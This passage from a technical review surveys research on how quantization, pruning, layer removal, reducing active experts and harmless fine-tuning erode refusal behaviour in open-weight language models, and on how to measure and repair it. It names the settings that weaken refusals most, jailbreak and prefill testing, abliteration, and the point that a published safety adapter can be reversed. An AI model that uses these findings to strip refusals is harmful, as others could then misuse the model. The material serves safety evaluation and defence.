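Most testers use another language model to label replies, and its errors can be larger than the margin. In Kaya's main test, which used prefilling, the automatic judge labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while the estimate from weighted human labels was 38.3%. The estimated effect of 4-bit quantization was +6.2 points from the judge's labels and +19.4 from the human labels, although the human estimate had a wide interval. Much of the disagreement involved replies that the test cut off at 128 tokens, just as the model was beginning to comply. A requirement should therefore name the judge and the maximum reply length, and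 require people to check a sample of the labels. That sample should include prompts on which the judge gave the original and the copy the same label, because it may have missed harm in both.

Incoherent replies inflate S if it is defined as the share of harmful requests that a model does not fulfil. A copy that produces only gibberish would score 100%. Kaya's judge had a separate "incoherent" label, which lets a tester report such replies and set a limit on them. A copy that has broken down completely will fail the usefulness condition, but one that breaks down only on the kind of prompt in the safety test may pass.

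Reusing the same prompts makes results comparable, but the results may not hold for other prompts. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying, 4-bit quantization appeared to make Qwen3-4B 10 points more compliant. On 400 new prompts, the rise was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. A developer can also train a model on public prompts, deliberately or not. Results can also depend on formatting. An early TAR model scored about 25% on hazardous biology questions in the standard format, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and extracted the answers from its full replies, it scored above 45%. Testers should hold back some prompts until the final test, give the same prompts to the original and the modified copy, and try more than one format.

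### A bad requirement and a repaired one

A promise that "the model's safety guardrails are robust to quantization and ordinary fine-tuning" leaves "safety", "robust" and "ordinary" undefined. A developer could defend it after almost any result, and a critic could refute it with one badly chosen training set.

A repaired version might read:

> The share of 1,000 held-out harmful requests that the model does not fulfil falls by less than 5 percentage points from the released 16-bit weights after each of three changes. The first is 4-bit quantization with a named tool, version and settings. The second is LoRA fine-tuning at rank 16 on either of two named harmless datasets for up to 1,000 steps, tested every 250 steps with three random seeds. The third is that fine-tuning, run to 1,000 steps, followed by that quantization. The claim covers copies that keep at least 90% of the released model's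 MMLU-Pro score, but not harmful training data, merging, abliteration or prefilled replies. A named judge labels complete replies, and people check a random sample. A copy passes if the lower end of the 90% interval for the change in its share, paired by request, is above −5 points and no more than 2% of its replies are incoherent.

The numbers are illustrative. This version requires testing 31 copies: one quantized, 24 fine-tuned checkpoints and six that are both fine-tuned and quantized. The tests need 31,000 replies, plus 1,000 from the original model, which is manageable with an automatic judge. It guarantees much less than the first version, but an outsider with the weights, the datasets and the held-out prompts could prove it wrong.

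## Compression: quantized, pruned and truncated copies

People who quantize, prune or truncate a model rarely mean to change what it refuses, but they alter the computation that refusal depends on. The effect on refusals varies so much between copies that a label such as "4-bit" predicts it poorly.

### What rounding does to a weight

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. At 4 bits the list has 16 values, and at 8 bits it has 256. Tools usually make a separate list for each small group of weights, often by spacing the values evenly between the lowest and highest weight in the group.

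Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.40 to 0.35. Sixteen evenly spaced values are 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.137 rounds to 0.15 and a weight of 0.012 rounds to 0. With 256 values the gap is about 0.003, and the same two weights round to 0.138 and 0.012. The largest possible rounding error falls from 0.025 to about 0.0015.

One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the highest weight in the example were 1.10, the 4-bit values would be 0.10 apart. With smaller groups, each large weight affects fewer others, but the file is larger because it stores a scale and a starting point for each group. If those two numbers take 16 bits each, a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 with groups of 32.

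Several formats and methods go by the name "4-bit":

- Round-to-nearest is the procedure just described. It is the default in MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips.
- GPTQ and AWQ store weights in a similar way but use sample text, called calibration data, to decide how to round. GPTQ adjusts later weights to make up for earlier errors, and AWQ rescales the most important inputs before rounding.
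- GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp, offers a ladder of precisions from Q8_0 (about 8.5 bits) down to Q2_K. Q4_K_M is its common 4-bit level.
- MXFP4 spaces its 4-bit values unevenly, with more of them near zero.

Two 4-bit copies of one model can be the same size but have quite different errors in individual weights. Kaya found that GPTQ's errors matched round-to-nearest's at about 0.3 and MXFP4's at about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of errors and 0 an unrelated one.

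### Why two 4-bit copies can behave differently

Refusal may drop after quantization because any disturbance of that size weakens it, or because of the particular errors in that quantized copy. Kaya's study of three small chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) is the most careful attempt to separate these explanations.

These paired tests used an 8-bit copy as a control because it predicts text almost exactly as well as the original, though it words most of its replies differently. One test used 562 harmful requests and forced each reply to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply from an abliterated copy of the same model. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts with no forced opening.

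When the opening was forced, 4-bit quantization raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2%. It lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with the jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%. Neither model changed significantly on the other test, and Qwen3-4B did not change significantly on either.

The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused 15.2% of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, up from 9.5%, so its lower compliance doesn't mean it had become better at recognising harm. Its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests stayed about the same.

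Kaya then took the rounding error E of each weight W and built models with weights W + aE. Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit copy, and setting it to −1 gives an error of the same size in the opposite direction, so the weight of 0.137 that rounded up to 0.15 would become 0.124. For six more versions of each model, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group or replaced them with random noise of equal size.

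| Copy | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening: change in harmful replies (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks: change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | conversion failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 4-bit error reversed | experimental | −3.0 | +3.7 |
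| Shuffled or random error, average of six | experimental | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The shuffled and random versions shifted the models by several points in either direction, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift. Halving the error gave roughly half the shift, and doubling it gave a larger one. For a given error pattern, size therefore affects the shift, but size alone doesn't predict whether a copy will refuse more or less.

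Six random versions per model is a small sample, and the evidence is clearer for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, so Llama may also generally tend to become somewhat more cautious when disturbed.

Using more bits per weight didn't reliably help at this level either. A round-to-nearest copy of Qwen2.5-3B with groups of 32 weights uses 5.00 bits per weight, the same as Q4_K_M, but its rate of harmful continuations still rose by 4.1 points.

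Compressed models are usually checked by how well they predict text, but these results suggest that this check can miss a change in compliance. The version of Llama with half the real error was already 5.8 points less compliant, yet the change in its prediction score was probably too small for the check to flag.

### Accuracy, broken replies and conflicting audits

Other measures of quality are no better as a substitute for a safety test. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply resembles a reference answer, held steady or improved. The largest fall was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which gained 8.5 points on quality and lost 68 on refusal.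 Seven of the ten were AWQ or GPTQ copies, and the study included only 11 such copies.

A developer probably can't correct for this by learning how quality and safety move together. Kadadekar tried 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, and in every one the relationship was positive for some models and negative for others.

Looking inside the model didn't help much either. Even in copies that had largely stopped refusing, the internal direction that triggers refusal barely changed, with a similarity above 0.97. Kaya also measured how far each copy's activity had moved along that direction. The activity had moved the expected way in the copies whose behaviour changed, but nearly as far in some whose behaviour did not.

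Kadadekar and Kaya report different results for Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's audit, refusal fell by 23 points under AWQ and 21 under GPTQ. In Kaya's study, the AWQ copy barely changed, and the GPTQ copy complied with fewer jailbreaks. The studies used different prompts and judges, which may account for the difference. They also used different conversions, and two AWQ copies made with different tools or calibration texts could behave differently if behaviour depends on the particular rounding errors.

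Kadadekar and Kaya do agree about Q4_K_M. In Kadadekar's audit, it changed no model's judged refusal rate by more than 3 points, and neither of Kaya's two copies shifted significantly. These results are encouraging, but they cover only eight copies of small models, and Kadadekar still rejected one of the audit's six copies on other safety checks.

Clinical tests also show that quantization can reduce refusals with little loss of accuracy. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, applied GPTQ to five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B did almost as well as before on medical exam questions, but it refused only 30.7% of 450 harmful medical requests, down from 37.3%. The paper reports the relative loss, 17.8%; the absolute drop is 6.6 percentage points. Its most alarming number, a 26.8% relative fall in the same model's score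 on emergency cases, comes from 19 conversations that the model graded itself.

Incoherent replies can badly distort a safety score. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) quantized two Qwen3 models and had another model judge whether their replies fulfilled harmful requests. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 4-bit quantization raised the harmful-compliance rate from 56.7% to 77.6%. But the researchers classed 42% of the 4-bit replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive, up from 3%.

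The 21-point rise means little because only 58% of the replies were coherent. At least about a fifth of all replies were therefore counted as fulfilling a harmful request despite being incoherent. The share that was both coherent and harmful could be anywhere from 36% to 58%, compared with 54% to 57% for the original model, so the compressed model may be much less dangerous or slightly more so.

The 4-billion-parameter model stayed coherent and followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. Its harmful-compliance rate rose from 14.7% to 19.0% on 300 prompts, and the share of requests to deceive someone that it complied with rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. The first rise is small for a test of that size, but Kaya measured a similar rise of 3.8 points for a related Qwen3-4B model on the same benchmark, which makes it more believable.

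The studies disagree much less about 8-bit copies. Twagirayezu and Mitra found no measurable loss of refusal. In the other three studies, the largest shift in refusal or harmful compliance was 4.3 points, in Agnihotri and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, which complied with 47.0% of requests to deceive someone, up from 42.7%. The other shifts were about 3 points or less. Kaya recommends 8 bits wherever memory allows. An 8-bit copy needs nearly twice as much memory as a 4-bit copy, and many people running models at home don't have that much.

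All of these tests concern honest weights, and don't cover planted flaws that appear only once someone quantizes the model.

### Removing weights and layers

Pruning changes a model differently, because it sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest alone. Wanda, a common pruning method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied Wanda to LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that takes images and text, and tested the pruned model on 420 harmful inputs.

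The original model was weakly protected, giving coherent refusals to 39.0% of the inputs and complying with the rest. Pruning 30% of the weights reduced refusals to 31.7%. Pruning half reduced them to 22.0%, and another 22.0% of the replies were incoherent. Harmful compliance also fell, from 61.0% in the original to 56.1% in the half-pruned copy, so a tester who looked only at that rate would have concluded that heavy pruning made the model safer. A 4-bit copy did better than the half-pruned one, with 33.9% refusals and few incoherent replies.

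Removing whole layers is more drastic. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the layers whose output differed least from their input, on the theory that these contribute least. The models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before the layers were removed, and 29% to 51% afterwards.

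These copies, however, kept at most 7% of the original model's score in mathematics and 5% in calling software tools, so a survival requirement with nearly any usefulness condition would exclude them. In practice, modifiers retrain a model after removing layers, and people use the retrained copy.

Whether refusal returns depends on the retraining data. Dhoka and colleagues retrained each pruned model on about a million tokens generated by its unpruned original. One recipe divided the tokens equally among six kinds of material, including a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B retrained with this recipe regained its earlier refusal behavior, including its tendency to refuse harmless prompts. It refused 59% of them, compared with 51% for the original.

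Another recipe used an automatic planner to allocate tokens where they would help most, and for Qwen it assigned none to the safety pool. The resulting copy refused 6% of harmless prompts and only 50% of unsafe ones, down from 97% in the original.

The study's combined score averaged the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. It was (97 + 49)/2 = 73 for the original and (50 + 94)/2 = 72 for the planner's copy. The score fell by only one point, although refusals of unsafe prompts fell by about half, because the copy answered more harmless prompts. A requirement that covers layer removal should therefore name the retraining data and set separate limits for the two rates.

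### Running fewer experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token and sets how much each contributes to the result. A modifier can delete experts from the model file, but a deployer can also leave the file unchanged and configure the software to run fewer experts per token. In vLLM and llama.cpp, two popular programs for running models, this takes a one-line change. A survival requirement that covers only edited weights would not cover this modification.

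In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) ran nine mixture-of-experts models with about two thirds of their usual experts, a setting that earlier work had recommended because it preserves accuracy. They wrapped 472 harmful requests in a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. Harmful compliance rose significantly in three of the models, by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by less than two points.

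The result depends heavily on the prompt. Without the jailbreak, Qwen1.5-MoE's compliance with the same requests showed no net change. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B, became safer under the jailbreak. Human readers confirmed the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE's compliance but put it at 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful replies.

How a model combines its experts partly explains this. Suppose the router gives four experts weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Dropping the last one lowers the total from 0.65 to 0.60, so the experts together contribute less to the output than they did in training. Some models avoid this by rescaling the weights to a fixed total. All five models that don't rescale became significantly more compliant at some reduced number of experts. Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3-30B became significantly more compliant, and only with 2 of its 8 experts,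 when its accuracy had also collapsed.

The damage happens early in the reply, as one would expect if refusal depends largely on the opening words. Of 101 Qwen1.5-MoE replies that turned harmful, 92 differed from the original model's reply at the first token. SafeStart, the paper's remedy, runs all the experts while the model reads the prompt and writes its first eight tokens, then switches to the smaller number of experts. Under the same jailbreak, this left the three affected models within 1.3 points of their original rates and kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at small batch sizes.

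SafeStart is less effective when harm enters later. Against a jailbreak that sets the opening words of the answer, one model's compliance rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 without it. SafeStart is also a patch to the serving software, so a developer can recommend it to deployers but can't build it into the weights.

### What a developer can do

The most direct step is for the developer to test compressed copies and publish them. At present, other people make almost all of these copies. If the developer publishes a tested file with its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, users can confirm that they have the same file the developer tested.

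Testing needs only modest computing resources, at least for small models. Kaya ran the study, including all its experimental versions, in about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimate that generating and judging replies to 1,416 requests takes minutes on a single professional graphics card.

A developer's official compressed copy still needs its own test results, because it can behave differently from the original. Qwen's official 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen1.5-MoE was 8.5 points less compliant under the jailbreak than the original, and it lost more accuracy than running fewer experts did.

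A developer that can't publish every copy can name the formats it supports, but it has to define them precisely. Twagirayezu and Mitra quantized Llama-3.1-8B twice with the same tool, precision and group size, changing only the calibration text. The copy calibrated on Wikipedia text answered 53.1% of one set of medical exam questions correctly. The copy calibrated on medical exam questions answered 26.9% correctly, barely better than guessing among four options. Both copies would carry the label "4-bit GPTQ". The experiment measured accuracy rather than refusal, which could be at least as sensitive. The definition of a supported format should therefore include the tool, version, group size and calibration text. For mixture-of-experts models, it should also include the minimum number of experts.

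A developer with many copies to check could start with a quick screen. Kadadekar noticed that copies that had lost refusals also tended to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways, and built a score from this change. The score flagged all ten dangerous copies for full testing and cleared 23 of the 45 copies screened. Kadadekar set the cut-off using those same 45 copies, so anyone using the score on other models would have to recalibrate it first.

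Compression can also aim to preserve safety. Ordinary methods try to keep the copy's outputs close to the original's in general, without regard to which differences matter. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second aim. Before rounding, their method adjusts the scaling and rotation of the weights to minimise

L = D(chat, copy) − α · D(base, copy),

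where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions for the next token, "chat" is the safety-trained model and "base" is the same model before that training. The first term pulls the copy towards the safe model. The second pushes it away from the untrained one, and it looks only at the 500 tokens on which those two models differ most. The researchers set α to 0.75. At 1.0, versions without this restriction to the most different tokens stopped producing sensible text.

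They tested the method in a demanding setting that rounds the model's internal activity to 4 bits as well as its weights. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on a safety benchmark at full precision, 57.5 with the best standard method and 60.1 with theirs, which recovered about half of the loss. On Qwen2-7B the gain was only 0.3 points. Their method takes slightly longer, at 26 minutes against 22 for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the benchmark is multiple-choice, and a model can pick the safe option but still write out the dangerous answer when asked. The method also needs the base model, so outsiders can use it only if the developer has released that too.

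Another approach, *Q-resafe* (2025), repairs a model after quantization, which according to Wee and colleagues requires additional curated data. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) shields the weights that matter most, and its tests cover English, Korean and Arabic. Elluru and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about shielding only a few parts of a model. When they pruned half the weights in only the 30 components most involved in LLaVA's refusals, the model refused 32.5% of harmful inputs, compared with 32.6% when they pruned components at random. In that model, at least, refusal seems to be spread too widely to preserve by protecting a few components.

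### How far small models are a guide

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that fit on one graphics card. Kaya's models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the models in Kadadekar's study and the clinical study have at most 8 billion. The largest model in any of these experiments is a mixture-of-experts model with 57 billion parameters, about 14 billion of them active for each token. The leading open-weight models are many times larger.

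Limited evidence suggests that larger models lose less. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusal rates by more than 60 points for Llama-3.2-1B, just over 20 for Llama-3.2-3B and between 12 and 16 for Mistral-7B. Agnihotri and colleagues saw replies become incoherent at 1.7 billion parameters but not at 4 billion. However, these models differ in more than size, and no study here follows one family from a few billion parameters to several hundred billion.

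The direction of an effect is even less likely to carry over to other models than its magnitude, since it differed between two models of the same size in Kaya's study. So these figures can't show whether a very large model's 4-bit copies are safe. The findings about measurement should carry over better, because accuracy scores don't measure refusal and judges can miscount incoherent replies, whatever the model's size.

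People may also compress larger models more heavily, because running one at home often requires going below 4 bits. Kadadekar's audit includes six copies at GGUF's lowest level, Q2_K. Two of these, both copies of models with about 7 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points of refusal with little or no loss of measured quality.

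## Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose

Unlike quantization and pruning, fine-tuning steers a model towards particular answers, and this can weaken refusal even when every training example is harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on robbing a bank, and it declined. After they trained it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, it replied with a numbered plan. When they used the same amount of training on maths word problems instead, it still refused.

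In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset with no harmful examples can make a leading model more willing to fulfil harmful requests. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (2026), Seth, Sadhu and colleagues credit them with showing this first.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusal

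Fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to minimise a loss,

L(θ) = −average of log p_θ(y | x),

where x is a request in the training set, y is the answer that goes with it, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. In a harmless dataset, every y is a helpful reply.

A model has no separate set of weights for refusing, so training it to summarise news also changes weights that its refusals depend on. The dataset contains no harmful requests that the model should refuse, so a training step that makes refusals less likely doesn't raise the loss, and later steps aren't pushed to correct it. The loss does fall when the model becomes more likely to start answering straight away. Because refusal depends largely on a reply's opening words, this tendency can carry over to harmful requests.

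The 2023 paper suggested two possible causes: the model forgets its safety training, or its tendency to be helpful overrides that training. Cao and colleagues tested for forgetting in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to each original model's internal activity to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied each probe unchanged to that model's fine-tuned versions.

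At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful and harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose harmful-compliance rate had risen by at least 10 points, compared with 87% in the other models. So the fine-tuned models still represented the request as harmful but were less likely to refuse it. The result is a little weaker for requests from other datasets, where the gap at the last token of the request also shrank, to 84% of its original size.

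A probe shows what information is present in a model but not whether the model uses it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by copying the final layer's activity from a safety-trained Llama model into its fine-tuned version at the point where the reply begins. This restored 97% of the original model's preference for a refusing word over a compliant one.

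The direction of the weight change matters as well as its size. When Nikkumbh and colleagues gave their multilingual model random weight changes as large as those from fine-tuning, they detected no rise in harmful Korean answers, whereas fine-tuning raised the rate by 14 points. A fine-tune that made the model better at summarising news still raised the Korean rate by 4.5 points, so the rise does not depend on the model getting worse at its task.

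### How much safety public fine-tunes lose

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models fine-tuned for uses such as medicine, finance and programming with the models they came from. On 1,000 jailbreak prompts, the average harmful-compliance rate was 44.5% for the originals and 53.8% for the fine-tunes. Nine of the ten fine-tunes complied more often than their originals. The largest rise, from 25.7% to 58.0%, was in a Chinese-language version of Phi-4-mini, and the average rise across the other nine was 6.8 points. The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge used, and a second judge put the originals' average at 17.0%.

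*Safety Direction Adapter*, published in November 2026, looks at a more varied group. The researchers collected 2,688 derivatives of the four recent 1-to-2-billion-parameter model families with the most fine-tunes on Hugging Face. A keyword search for terms about fine-tuning and safety narrowed these to 1,298. A language model then checked whether each model card described the task, method, training data and safety measures, and the researchers picked a varied shortlist by hand. They ended up with 14 models from two families, including the two original chat models. This process favours well-documented models, so the result isn't a random sample of Hugging Face.

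The eight Llama derivatives averaged 50.9 out of 100 on safety, compared with 55.8 for the original chat model. The four Qwen derivatives averaged 0.7 points higher on safety than their original chat model, but their acceptance rate for harmless requests was 20.1 points lower.

The Llama average probably overstates accidental loss. One of the eight is the base model from before Meta's safety training, and another is an abliterated model. Two more were probably built on that base model, because at the layer the researchers measured, their weights differ from the chat model's by 18.3%, the same as the base model's. If so, they had no chat-model safety training to lose. The remaining four lost 0.6 points on average, ranging from a loss of 5.7 to a gain of 6.2. The model that gained, a Russian-language fine-tune, was also the one that improved in Behrouzi and colleagues' test.

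Even these differences are uncertain. The researchers used three AI judges, which all agreed on only 22% of the replies they checked.

### Which choices matter

Controlled experiments provide clearer evidence because the researchers know exactly what the training changed. Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a library for measuring and repairing this kind of damage, and used it to train LoRA adapters on several kinds of harmless data. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests.

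| Model | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning on maths did little damage to safety and general instructions did a lot, but the effect of code ranged from almost nothing to the loss of most refusals. Cao and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 of their LoRA runs on seven models, while maths problems did so in only one model.

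The form of the answers in the training data may matter more than their subject. When Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Training on medical exam questions never raised compliance that much in Cao and colleagues' tests.

Screening the data has limited benefit. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their effect on the weights resembled that of harmful training data. After training on the 100 least similar examples, every model they tried still had a harmful-compliance rate above 50%.

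Full fine-tuning damages a model's safety more than training a LoRA adapter does. In Cao and colleagues' experiments with instruction data, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA training and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning for the same number of steps.

An adapter's advantage over full fine-tuning shrinks with more training. Guo and colleagues' version of the same model started with a rate of 6.2%. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, repeated five times, raised the rate to 75.4%, and 5,000 examples raised it to 71.2%. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

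Their full fine-tuning was unusually harsh, however. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. A survival requirement that covers only copies that keep at least 90% of the original score would exclude both of these copies but include the two LoRA copies, which kept at least 95%. The 44.8% figure is therefore more relevant to a developer.

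The effect of the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, is harder to isolate because both groups changed it along with the method, using higher rates for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who attribute much of the damage to aggressive training settings. In a related test, Nikkumbh and colleagues applied only a quarter of the finished weight change. The harmful Korean rate still rose by 4.0 points, with no detectable fall in the task score, so gentler training may reduce the problem without removing it.

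Results also vary by chance. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, and harmful-compliance rates differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A modifier who tests one run and releases another could easily miss a failure.

### Protecting refusals during training

A simple precaution is to mix harmful requests paired with refusals into the training data. The loss then rises when refusals weaken, so training counteracts the weakening. The evidence for particular ways of doing this is mixed. In Seth and colleagues' comparison, Lisa, which alternates between safety data and the modifier's own data, was one of several methods that barely outperformed unprotected training.

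A modifier can also limit side effects by choosing the task data more carefully. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) describes a method for selecting these training examples. In a medical test, it kept truthfulness and social bias from worsening as much but sacrificed some medical accuracy, because most of the examples that improved accuracy also affected those other behaviours. The experiments did not measure refusal.

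SafeGrad constrains the updates themselves. At each step it computes the change g that would help with the task and the change s that would help with a set of safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that g·s is negative, it replaces g with

g − (g·s / s·s) s,

which removes the part of the task update that works against safety. When Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on legal data, it refused 51.9% of harmful requests without this protection and 93.6% with it. The protected model also scored 10.1 points higher on a law test. But the original model refused only 80.3%, so SafeGrad did more than preserve its behaviour, and the extra refusals could extend to harmless requests.

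### Repairing the finished model

Refusal is often easy to restore, probably because the model can still recognise harm. Guo and colleagues reduced harmful compliance to 0% with 10 safety examples after the short fine-tuning and 50 after the long one. General test scores mostly held up, although one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Zero harmful compliance doesn't rule out new refusals of harmless requests.

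Some repairs need no further training. Task Arithmetic computes

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + α(θ_safe − θ_original),

where θ_safe is a copy of the original model with extra safety training and α sets the strength. Seth and colleagues used it on their medical model. With α at 0.2, it recovered about half of the lost refusals in three seconds. A full-strength version in a separate run cut refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options. SafeMerge, which blends weights only in the layers where safety seems to have suffered, did slightly better overall.

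Safety Direction Adapter reverses the logic of abliteration. It finds a direction v in the original chat model in much the same way, then changes each selected weight matrix W by

ΔW = λ·v(vᵀW).

With λ at 0.2, this increases the matrix's existing output along that direction by 20%. One small adapter file can work with many fine-tunes of the same original model.

NeST, Behrouzi and colleagues' method, requires training, but only of about 400,000 parameters per model. It finds the neurons whose activity best distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, groups those that behave alike, and trains one shared adjustment for each group. The groups come from the original model, so a modifier can reuse them on any fine-tune of that model.

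| Repair | Tested on | Safety before and after | Effect on usefulness, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic, α = 0.2 | Medical fine-tune, 3 billion parameters | Refusals 57.5% → 72.0% | Medical accuracy −0.6 |
| SafeMerge | The same model | Refusals 57.5% → 72.0% | Medical accuracy +2.5 |
| NeST | Ten public fine-tunes | Harmful compliance 53.8% → 0.8% | On the original models: maths −0.9, science −4.9, general knowledge −3.7 |
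| Safety Direction Adapter | Eight Llama derivatives, 1 billion parameters | Safety score 50.9 → 59.3 | Harmless requests accepted −2.1; knowledge and reasoning unchanged |
| Safety Direction Adapter | Four Qwen derivatives, 27 billion parameters | Safety score 52.7 → 58.3 | Harmless requests accepted −7.6; knowledge and reasoning −2.5 |

NeST's result is by far the most impressive, but its side effects are the least certain. Behrouzi and colleagues measured general ability on the original models, so it is unclear whether a repaired medical model is still good at medicine. They also report that the original models, once repaired, refused only 0.9% of harmless questions. But those questions were ordinary reasoning problems from the same dataset as the harmless training examples, which makes them an easier test than harmless requests that sound dangerous.

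The gains from Safety Direction Adapter are smaller and less certain. Scoring the same replies with one judge instead of three could turn a safety gain into a loss. Three of the eight Llama derivatives also got worse on an average of safety, cyber misuse, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability. Still, the side effects were smaller than those of SafetyLock, a rival method that steers the model's activity while it runs. SafetyLock cut acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points on the same models.

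A general safety test can also miss the damage that matters most for a particular use. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell by only 4 points. But on prompts designed to elicit unlawful lending decisions, the share of its replies citing characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. A weight repair combined with steering raised refusals of ordinary harmful requests above their level before fine-tuning, but the share of replies citing such characteristics fell only to 83%.

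### What a developer can build in

A developer controls the model only until release, and adding more safety training before then does not reliably protect it from later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B extra training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Both versions then refused every harmful request in the test. After LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the harmful-compliance rate was 58.8% for the version trained on 256 requests and 31.2% for the version trained on about 10,000, compared with 44.8% for the model without the extra training. The larger set also lowered the model's MMLU score by 5.6 points before any LoRA training. On Qwen2.5-7B, both versions complied with harmful requests more often than the ordinary model after the same LoRA training.

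Defences built to resist tampering may also help somewhat with harmless fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues measured an average harmfulness score of 0.35 without a defence and 0.26 with one.

The other protections depend on the modifier, since only the modifier can choose the data and training settings, add safety examples or constrain the updates. Someone who later downloads the fine-tune usually has neither the training data nor a record of the settings, so they can only repair the finished weights. Whoever applies a remedy also has to retest the result, because the same repair can help one fine-tune and harm another.

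A developer can make this work easier by publishing the materials it needs, such as a small set of safety examples, the safety-trained copy that Task Arithmetic requires, and a ready-made safety adapter or list of NeST's neuron groups. Publishing the adapter carries some risk, because anyone can reverse its sign and use it to weaken refusals.

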